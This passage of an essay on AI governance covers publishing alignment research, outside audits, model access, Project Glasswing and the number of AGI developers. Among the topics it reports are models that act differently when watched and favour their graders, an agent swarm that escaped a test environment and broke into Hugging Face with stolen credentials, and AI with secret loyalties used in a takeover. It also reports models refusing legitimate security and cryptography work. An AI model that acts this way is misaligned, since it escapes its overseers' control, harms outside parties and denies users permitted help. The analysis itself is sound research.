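that is, when p is above one third. If Kokotajlo is right that competitors will race regardless, p is close to 1 and publishing clearly helps. The pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 support him, because they were only partial.

### Whether publishing would help rivals catch up

Training from human feedback began as alignment research and became one of the most commercially useful techniques in AI. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used the same approach to make ChatGPT a few months later. A company that wanted to protect its lead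 would have had a good commercial reason to keep the technique secret.

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* concedes this point. It places methods on a spectrum, with tests, monitoring systems and tools for studying a model's inner workings near the harmless end. For mixed methods such as training from feedback, it suggests removing the details that would help a rival build stronger AI and accepting a small loss when that is impossible.

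The loss could be larger than the post suggests. The post also claims that alignment methods don't help anyone win wars or build better products, but a sensible general wouldn't give weapons to an AI that might ignore orders. A state that learned how to make its AI reliable could therefore use it for many more military tasks. Publishing might still be worthwhile for a government that feared a rival's runaway AI more than a rival's obedient one.

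Findings can help competitors too, as OpenAI's graph of o1's performance did. If companies reported the scores of their best internal models, as Kokotajlo proposes, competitors would learn which abilities were within reach, and investors would have more reason to fund work on them. Kokotajlo replies that people exaggerate this drawback, since foreign adversaries will probably find out by spying. His argument is less convincing for American competitors, which are unlikely to spy on one another as effectively as a foreign state.

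Helping competitors catch up shortens the leader's lead. The loss of safety is significant if the leader would have spent the extra months testing its AI, but small if it would have spent them building a stronger model.

### What outsiders find

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help with simulated misuse, including developing bioweapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

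Each company had designed its tests around the faults it worried about most, so the exchange gave both of them checks they had not thought of or had not emphasised. But the models were already on sale, and neither company could inspect how the other had trained its models. The companies could therefore find bad behaviour but not determine its cause.

Some outsiders have also been able to look at training. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the safety group Apollo Research, lists results from the group's earlier work with OpenAI. In one study, models behaved differently when they knew they were being tested or overseen. In another, models increasingly favoured a grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leaders as training went on, which is the problem Paul Christiano warned about in Toronto. OpenAI's own staff took part in the research, so they might have found these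 problems without Apollo. But without a published result, other developers would not have known to look for them.

Kokotajlo's figure of 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower measures effort. The number of faults found would grow by less, because many of the extra researchers would find the same ones. A thousand people who can only ask a model questions may also learn less than ten people who can examine its training. Even so, a few dozen employees with a product to release have a strong incentive to believe that it is safe, and outsiders don't share that bias.

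### Why a tyrant would want aligned AI

The chief executive in the AI Futures Project's story needed a method for making an AI loyal to him before he could begin his takeover. Publishing such methods could therefore make it easier for somebody to use an AI to seize power, though it could also prevent catastrophes in which people lose control of one.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this trade-off. It defines alignment in relation to a target, the person or group whose goals the AI pursues. In principle, the target could include everyone whose interests matter morally, and the AI would then have no reason to mistreat anyone. In practice, anyone with enough access can use the same methods to give the AI a different target. Its developers have that access, as does a thief who has stolen the model or a government that can coerce the developers.

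The danger varies from one method to another, depending on how precisely it lets people steer an AI and who is able to use it:

| Method | What it does | How it could help someone seize power |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Rewards the answers that people, or another AI, prefer | It makes the AI better at following instructions, including harmful ones. Developers also train models to refuse such requests, but a small amount of further training can undo this. |
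| Representation engineering | Alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty | Anyone with access to the model's internals can strengthen or weaken a trait at will. |
| Corrigibility | Makes an AI accept correction instead of defending its current goals | Whoever is in a position to correct the AI can give it any goal. |
| Robustness | Keeps an AI's behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations and when users try to trick it | It offers little direct help, because it makes the AI harder to redirect. It could also preserve a badly chosen goal. |

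Researchers at Anthropic acknowledged the problem in 2022 when they published constitutional AI, a form of learning from feedback in which an AI makes most of the judgements. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote the researchers' warning that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

A takeover involves many steps, so its leader needs an AI that keeps following him as his plans change. An AI with fixed goals would be less useful to him, because it would stop cooperating once his wishes differed from those goals. But if developers gave it the wrong goals, nobody could easily correct them, and the danger of misalignment would return.

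Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some of the most influential alignment methods probably do make catastrophic misuse more likely, although they call the question speculative and examine only a few methods. They don't think this is enough reason to give up on alignment, because the reduction in the other risk may be larger. Suppose, as an illustration, that a disobedient AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and an obedient one has a 10% chance, because its owners might misuse it. A new method raises the chance that an AGI will obey from 50% to 80%. The total risk before and after is

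0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 30%

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18%

The risk of misuse rises from 5% to 8%, but the total risk falls by 12 percentage points. The method reduces the total risk as long as an obedient AGI is less dangerous than a disobedient one. If its owners were so ruthless that an obedient AGI had a 70% chance of causing a catastrophe, the method would raise the total risk from 60% to 66%.

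The paper recommends more work on robustness and on AI control, which means monitoring and restricting an AI that might be disloyal instead of relying on it to have good goals. It also recommends that research papers on alignment discuss how malicious people could use the method, and that safety tests cover misuse by the developer itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put much of their hope in governance. Slowing the race or requiring outside risk assessments could reduce both dangers at once, while several technical methods reduce one and increase the other.

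Keeping alignment methods secret would do little to stop a plotter at the leading company, because he already has its methods. It would mainly stop other people from obtaining an equally obedient AI, which might prevent a second takeover attempt but would also leave him without a strong opponent. Publishing the methods would help him only if another developer had solved a problem that his company had not.

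He would have more to fear from published methods for detecting secret loyalties, since any auditor could use them against him. But he could test his AI against them in private until it passed. Auditors would therefore have to keep some of their tests secret, even if they published the general approach.

### What developers publish and withhold

Leading American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release safety documents with most of their major models, and in 2026 Anthropic described in detail break-ins by its models. A California law that took effect in January 2026 required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish the principles they train their models to follow.

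Some methods are public too. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool anyone can run that uses AI to test other models for bad behaviour. But developers usually withhold their training data, most of their training code and the parameters of their best models. A competitor can learn what went wrong with Claude and roughly how Anthropic tried to fix it, but cannot repeat the process. These disclosures fall well short of the reproducible releases that *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* recommends.

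A safety finding can also be hard to separate from a trade secret. On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported concerns that OpenAI's new Astra model was difficult to monitor. The story was based on leaks about a supposed new design. To explain fully why a model is hard to monitor, a company may have to reveal how the model works, which is what its competitors most want to know.

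### The OpenAI dismissals

A month later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and their colleague Jasmine Wang. The company and the three researchers disagree about why.

The dispute goes back to July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked the evaluation group METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact inside OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

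The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals on 1 October. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later they published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies and gave their own explanations on social media:

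- Korbak says OpenAI told him, but would not put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter adds that the company was still developing its policies for such an investigation and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
- Balesni had been discussing the monitoring agreement with people outside OpenAI. The letter says that he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and understood that senior people supported the work. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.
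- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she reported it within minutes.

Korbak and colleagues also deny giving The Information its story about Astra. They say the story damaged their own efforts to limit designs that are hard to monitor.

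OpenAI answered on 9 October. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not specify the violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

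Both sides could be partly right. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make AI safer, especially if the company is still writing the rules. OpenAI also has good reasons to control sensitive information, some of which would help hackers or competitors. But it has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the policies were as clear as it says or whether the three broke them. Wang's case, as she describes it, has little to do with sharing safety research.

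The dismissals could reduce openness whichever side is right. Kokotajlo's plan depends on employees feeling able to criticise their company's safety claims in public. If they do not know which conversations they could be dismissed for, they will probably share less than the rules allow. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety groups.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI kept working with METR, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce assess OpenAI's models and safeguards. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded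 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Their fear of restricted access was better founded. In September, after Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but agrees that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI did agree that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to learn what Apollo's staff were not allowed to examine.

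## Wider access to the most capable models

A developer can publish everything it knows about alignment and still keep its best model to itself. A takeover needs exclusive access to that model, so a more direct remedy is to let other people use it. How much this weakens the developer depends on the terms of access. Most customers of an AI company use a model that runs on the company's computers, so the company can switch it off.

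### Four degrees of access

| Access | Who can use the model | Who can refuse service | Who can alter the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Some or all of the developer's staff | The developer's leaders | The developer |
| Government and chosen partners | Organisations that the developer selects, sometimes with its government's approval | The developer and its government | The developer |
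| Paid access | Anyone who pays and accepts the terms | The developer and its government | The developer, which may let customers adjust a version of their own |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Nobody, once people have downloaded the model | Anyone with the hardware and some skill |

Paid access spreads the benefits of a model much further than it spreads control. The owner can record what customers ask, replace the model overnight, ration it or close an account. A parliamentary committee that used a company's model to investigate that company would be sending the company its questions in advance. In June 2026 the export controls cut off every Claude Fable 5 customer at once.

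Nobody can take back open weights, so they give users the best protection against an owner who turns hostile. But they also let criminals train away the model's refusals, and the developer can't correct a fault in copies that other people run. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its parameters, so an army that downloaded a foreign model might be running one with a secret loyalty.

A court, a legislature or a national laboratory could also keep its own copy of a closed model on its own hardware. It could then go on using the model even if the company objected, and the parameters would not become public. But it would have to protect the copy from theft, and the model would soon be obsolete unless the institution received each new version promptly.

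### The case against a monopoly

Cotra argues that people can protect themselves from a powerful AI only if they have one about as good. The argument works well for hacking and for legal or political attacks, which a capable defender can answer, but badly for threats like an engineered virus, because knowing how to make a virus doesn't protect anyone from catching it.

The institutions that restrain powerful people need strong AI too. Anthropic had to use Claude to search 481 million transcripts for misbehaviour. A judge or reporter who obtained the same transcripts would also need an AI to search them, and would be unwise to rely on Claude to judge its own behaviour. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, rival companies test the leading AI for hidden loyalties, but their own AI is too weak to find any.

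Wide use also brings faults to light, as it did when Amazon warned the White House about Claude Fable 5's safeguards.

Permission to use a model is worth little to someone who can't afford to use it much. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day. A newspaper would have to pay $600,000 to give one reporter that much for 250 working days. The developer also owns or rents the chips, so it can give its own work priority when they are scarce.

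Sam Altman made a political case against monopoly in an August 2026 interview, reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026). He worried that a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everybody else without a say. He thought fear of losing control of AI could lead to this, because some people are so anxious to protect the world that they conclude, "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety." Wheatley takes this as a reference to Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

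Altman describes the psychology of an interim regime quite well, but his own company, OpenAI, is an awkward example of the alternative. It released two open-weight models in 2025, but its most powerful models are closed, and it had restricted Astra about two weeks before the interview. Even if everyone in the world had a paid OpenAI account, OpenAI would still decide what the model did and who could keep using it.

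### Rules that would spread access

Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally. The government, competitors and critics could then buy the same models, and it would be illegal for a company's staff to spend months secretly working with a far better model than anyone else had.

A company has to test a model before it sells it, so the rule needs an exception for testing, and its length matters a great deal. If software doubled every 11 days, a company that tested for a month would be using a model about six times as good as the one on sale. The rule also forbids a cautious company from using a dangerous model in private to repair the damage that such models might do. The company would have to sell the model to everyone or stop using it. A workable version might let the company delay general sale, provided independent bodies got access as soon as its own staff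 did.

Cotra's second rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and to have internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them differently. This would help even if only one company had the best AI. But many steps towards power are legal, such as buying chips, lobbying and giving a favoured politician excellent advice. Laws also differ between countries, and a head of government with a compliant parliament can change them. The rule would help most at the start of a plot, when someone has to give the AI a secret loyalty.

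Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share their AI's capabilities with several independent bodies, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. The second recommendation can backfire. Suppose that an army buys from three suppliers, and that each one independently has a 10% chance of having installed a secret loyalty. If a plotter needs two of the three, the chance of a successful plot is

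3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

compared with 10% for an army that relied on one supplier. If any one of the three is enough, the chance rises to

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

A small force can be enough for a coup, as it was in Dahomey and Ghana, so an army has to limit what each supplier's AI controls and make sure the rest could stop it.

All these proposals need somebody outside the company to check compliance:

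| Proposal | What an inspector would have to establish | How a company could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Sell every model used internally | Which models run on the company's chips, and whether customers get the same ones at full strength | Sell a weakened copy, charge an absurd price or describe ordinary use as testing |
| Train models to obey the law | What went into the training, and whether internal copies behave like the one the inspector examined | Retrain a copy after the inspection |
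| Share capabilities with several bodies | Who has access, how much computing power they get and who chose them | Pick friendly bodies, or cut off any that become troublesome |
| Buy from several suppliers | Whether the models have separate origins, and how much each one controls | Sell one underlying model through several firms |

Part of this is technically easy. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Anthropic already publishes hashes of its unreleased reports on software flaws, so that outsiders can later check the reports against them. An inspector could use a hash to confirm that a company was running the model it had submitted. But a hash can't prove that the company has no other model. For that, the inspector would need records of everything the company's chips were doing, and no leading developer is known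 to give these to outsiders.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too dangerous to sell. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that, to let them secure their own systems, it would give access to eleven large American organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access.

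Anthropic expected other developers, some of them less careful, to have similar models soon, and wanted to give defenders a head start. It also lacked safeguards that could stop the public from misusing the model. Participants got up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. The programmer Willison thought the restriction was necessary.

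The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

In a progress report on 22 May, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

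About 150 more organisations joined in June, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also suggests that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had them. The others benefited when a partner such as Microsoft fixed a product they used, but they could not use the model to examine their own systems.

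Ten days later, the American government's export controls forced Anthropic to shut down Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says that the company later restored the model for a set of American organisations, with the government's approval. A foreign power company could therefore lose a tool it relied on for protection because of a quarrel between Anthropic and the American government.

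In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI was faster, restricting its Astra-class models on 7 August, four months after the launch of Glasswing. These dates give only a rough idea of the gap, since each company used its own tests and neither announced its model on the day it first worked. A few days after restricting Astra, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models had often refused many defenders' requests, because the safeguards against attackers blocked them too.

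Anthropic also loosened its rules. In October it created three levels of access for security professionals, all of which include Mythos 5.1, and moved Glasswing's members to one of them. People who don't qualify still can't use Mythos 5.1.

Glasswing did more to guard against misuse than against monopoly. None of the launch partners Anthropic named was a court, legislature or newspaper, and they received the model to examine their own software, not to examine Anthropic. One partner, Google, is among Anthropic's main competitors, so at least one rival could see what the model could do. But Anthropic chose who took part, and there was no agreed way for a private company to decide whose systems to protect first. Anthropic itself suggested that it might eventually be better for an independent body to run the work.

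### Flaws found and flaws fixed

A head start helps defenders only if they use it to repair flaws. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. Anyone can read the code of such software, and volunteers maintain much of it. On 2 November the dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had examined 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, including more than 3,000 without an outside check, and knew of 629 repairs, about 12% of the number reported.

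The harshest assessment comes from the security firm VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, while nearly 12,000 new findings had arrived. It credited Anthropic with finding 442 officially catalogued flaws, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026. Attackers had exploited two of the 442.

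KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared these claims with Anthropic's data. VulnCheck had counted only flaws with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, whereas the figure of 629 includes every repair Anthropic knows of, whether or not the maintainer answered its report. Neither figure includes what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repaired in their own products. KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, but agrees that Anthropic is leaving much of the work to maintainers.

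VulnCheck thinks the low number of exploited flaws shows that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if defenders were repairing flaws before attackers found them. The catalogue can't settle which explanation is right, because it leaves out tens of thousands of findings that Anthropic has not published.

The quality of the reports varied a lot. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had assessed 34 of the 45 reports he received. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor.

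pancake (2026), who maintains the program-analysis tool radare2, describes the opposite experience in *Myths in R2Land*. He received 372 well-written reports, and none he tested was a false alarm. He had already fixed everything OpenAI's tools had found, so a second company's model was catching problems they had missed. But he maintains more than a million lines of code alone, as a hobby, with a policy of fixing known vulnerabilities within 24 hours. By comparison, he estimates that Mozilla's 271 fixes took more than 100 developers about two months.

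AI can also repair flaws, but less reliably than it finds them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious, complicated flaws under various conditions. Both had a low success rate, often closing one route for an attacker but leaving another open, or changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, and six difficult flaws are not a fair sample of ordinary bugs. But for now, skilled people still have to check the repairs, and wider access to the models doesn't remove the need for them.

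### When attackers gain more than defenders

The main objection to wide access is that criminals and hostile states will use the models too. Recent tests of the models' hacking ability make this objection stronger than it was at the beginning of 2026.

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to break into a small, weakly defended company network simulated by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then built a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

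AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and no security team was watching the network. Real attackers would often have to get past safeguards and a security team, and would start without the extra access. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, concludes that the model could endanger real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws, but their evasion scores were almost the same, at 52% and 51%. A network with alert defenders may therefore be much harder to attack than Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still thinks organisations need to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

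The public version of a closed model is less useful to attackers, because its owner can make it refuse requests and can watch for suspicious customers. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, somebody who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). But repeated attempts also give OpenAI more opportunities to notice, and it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

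These protections disappear with open weights. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated how long defenders have before attackers can download a comparable model. If that lag held for both models, open-weight models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in October or November and would reach GPT-6.2 Astra's around the middle of 2027. Withholding a model for longer than the lag gives defenders little extra protection against criminals, who could use an open-weight one instead.

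How much a delay helps depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose that they have the model D months before attackers do, and that they repair half of the remaining flaws every h months. When attackers get the model, the share of flaws still open is

2^(−D/h)

After a six-month delay, a large software company that repairs half of its remaining flaws every two months would have 12.5% left, while a volunteer project that needs a year to repair half would have 71% left. Two more months of delay would reduce these figures to 6% and 63%. Paying for enough help to double the volunteers' speed would leave them with 50% after six months, which would protect them better than the longer delay.

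The formula treats every flaw as equally important, but one may be enough for an attacker. If defenders have a 90% chance of repairing each of ten flaws, there is a 65% chance that at least one remains (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Attackers often need several flaws in sequence, though, which makes each repair more valuable. A repair also protects nobody until users install it, and attackers can study a published repair to learn what was wrong.

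Wide access favours attackers when repairs are slow, as with rarely updated industrial equipment, or when the attack uses a disease, because people can't fix their own vulnerability to it. It favours defenders when they can examine their own systems first and when one repair protects millions of users. For software, giving many defenders early access and releasing the model to everyone after a short delay looks better than either immediate release or indefinite secrecy.

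However, during any such delay the developer has a weapon that most of its potential victims lack. It can lower this danger by including foreign organisations, competitors and public institutions among the early users, and by letting an outsider inspect the records of its own use of the model. If the executive branch chooses the early users, it might leave out the legislators and judges who are supposed to restrain it.

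### The cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld discoveries as well as models. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always been in the underlying mathematics. Both companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their models, including internal ones, to prevent them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

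The case for secrecy is stronger here than for ordinary software, because publishing the details now would help attackers a great deal and do little for most defenders. A maintainer has to know where a bug is to fix it, but an organisation can switch to newer cryptography without knowing what is wrong with the old kind. Published standards designed to resist quantum computers rely on different mathematics, and the companies say their discoveries do not affect those standards.

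Switching takes time, even for companies that know why it is urgent. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Switching also can't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies quote in support of their position, accepts the need for careful disclosure. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), she argues against slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories can make the same discoveries. If researchers in democratic countries stopped looking, they might learn of a weakness only after somebody had used it. The companies similarly argue that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them.

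Her argument supports continuing to look for weaknesses, as the companies intend to do, but it fits less well with keeping the best tools for the search inside two companies. A university cryptographer who asks Claude or GPT to attack a widely used system may now be refused, although such attacks are a normal part of a cryptographer's work. The companies could give vetted cryptographers access to less restricted models, as they have done for people who repair software.

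The secrecy also means that only two companies and the US government know about the weaknesses, and the National Security Agency's job includes breaking foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Other governments have to trust the companies' claim that there is no immediate threat to the public. They can protect themselves by changing their cryptography, but until they finish, they depend on the restraint of everyone who knows how to break the old systems.

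## One developer or several

How many organisations may build AGI is a separate question from how many people may use it. One company could build every leading AI model and sell them to the whole world, or ten companies could each build one and keep it to themselves. Someone who favours wide access can therefore still want very few builders.

### Another project, another chance of disaster

The main argument for few builders is that every project adds a risk. Suppose that five developers each build an AGI, that each has a 5% chance of losing control of it, and that one such failure is enough to ruin everything. The chance of at least one failure is

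1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

compared with 5% for a single project. If the developers shared their alignment methods and this cut each one's risk to 1%, the total would be

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

Five well-informed projects would then be about as safe as one project using the old methods, but one project using the new methods would be safer still.

These sums assume that each project fails or succeeds independently. In practice, developers train their models in similar ways and may all overlook the same fault. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a shared fault defeats all five projects at once, and that each also has a 1% chance of failing for its own reasons. Each project's risk is still about 5%, but the total is much lower than before:

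1 − 0.96 × 0.99⁵ = 8.7%

Sharing alignment methods lowers each developer's risk, but it makes a joint failure more likely if the methods have an unnoticed flaw.

Developers also differ in how careful they are. If four have a 1% risk and the fifth has 21%, the average is still 5% and the total is 24.1%. Closing the careless project would cut the total to 3.9%, whereas closing a careful one would leave it at 23.3%. A government would gain much more from finding the careless developer than from reducing the number of projects. If it merged all five and put the careless developer's managers in charge, the risk could be 21%.

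The most important assumption is that a single failure is enough to cause disaster. If the other developers' AGIs could contain a rogue one, so that disaster required three failures out of five, the risk with independent failures would be only 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single project. The shared fault would raise it to about 4%.

### A vulnerable world

The AI researcher Aaron Scher, who has argued in online comments for fewer projects, thinks that one failure would probably be enough, because people die easily and an attacker can extort them by threatening their families. He points out that assassins have killed about 8% of American presidents in office. He also expects superintelligence to pack a century of technological progress into about five years, producing many lethal inventions. He doubts that well-behaved AIs could find a defence against each one in time.

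Scher applies an older idea to AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept such a discovery secret for long. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, and that would have spread the secret. Eventually, some of the many people able to build a bomb would have used one.

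The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world output for more than a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

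Bostrom's black balls also include technologies that may be expensive, such as a "safe first strike" weapon, which gives whoever attacks first such an advantage that even ordinary leaders have a strong reason to use it. AGI could be dangerous in both ways. A few governments might fear one another's AGIs enough to attack, and later, when chips are cheaper, an individual might build an AGI. *AGI in a vulnerable world* adds that the danger could arrive suddenly if individuals get much more computing power and an unsafe AGI is much easier to build than a safe one.

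Bostrom's general remedy is much stronger policing and global governance, which could mean constant surveillance of everybody. A lasting limit on the number of AGI developers would require the same. A government could immediately close all but one of its own AGI projects, but this would not stop foreign developers, whose best open-weight model is only about three months behind.

### Obedient AGI in many hands

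The risk calculation so far has been about AGIs that escape control. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd argues that having many builders would be dangerous even if every AGI did what its owner wanted.

Herd expects developers to build AGIs that follow orders, partly because this seems easier than giving an AI good values and partly because people who run AGI projects like power. He also expects progress to be slow enough that the first AGI could stop its rivals only by breaking into their systems and then monitoring everyone. This might fail or start a nuclear war, and the AGI's owners might lose their nerve. More and more people would then acquire AGIs that can improve themselves. Eventually one owner would tell an AGI to hide, build automated factories underground or in space, and attack once it was strong enough. Herd thinks the first owner to do this would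 probably win, and would tend to be the most ruthless, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction.

This argument depends heavily on the number of owners. If each has a 1% chance per year of ordering such an attack, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is 39.5% with five owners and 99.3% with fifty.

A commenter objected that this is contradictory, because if the first attacker can defeat everybody else, the first developer could have done the same, so stopping the rivals was not so hard. Herd replied that an attack can be bloody and dangerous and still succeed. This answers the objection if conscience or fear holds the first developer back. But if the first developer lacks the ability, a later attacker facing many other AGIs should find the task even harder, unless it can grow in secret for a long time.

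After the discussion, Herd thought that people could survive for a while, but not indefinitely, with a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, much as the world has survived with nine nuclear states. He hopes that the first governments to hold AGI will agree to stop anyone else from building it and share the benefits widely. He also came to think that the first holders would probably try to stop others even if doing so was risky.

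### What more teams do to a race

More builders may also make each project more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, giving up safety to gain speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level.

Two other quantities affect the choice. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing: at 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The other is µ, the range over which the teams' capabilities vary. When µ is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and there are n teams, the chance of disaster is

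1 − µ/(en)

as long as µ is less than en. With e and µ both equal to 1, the results are:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

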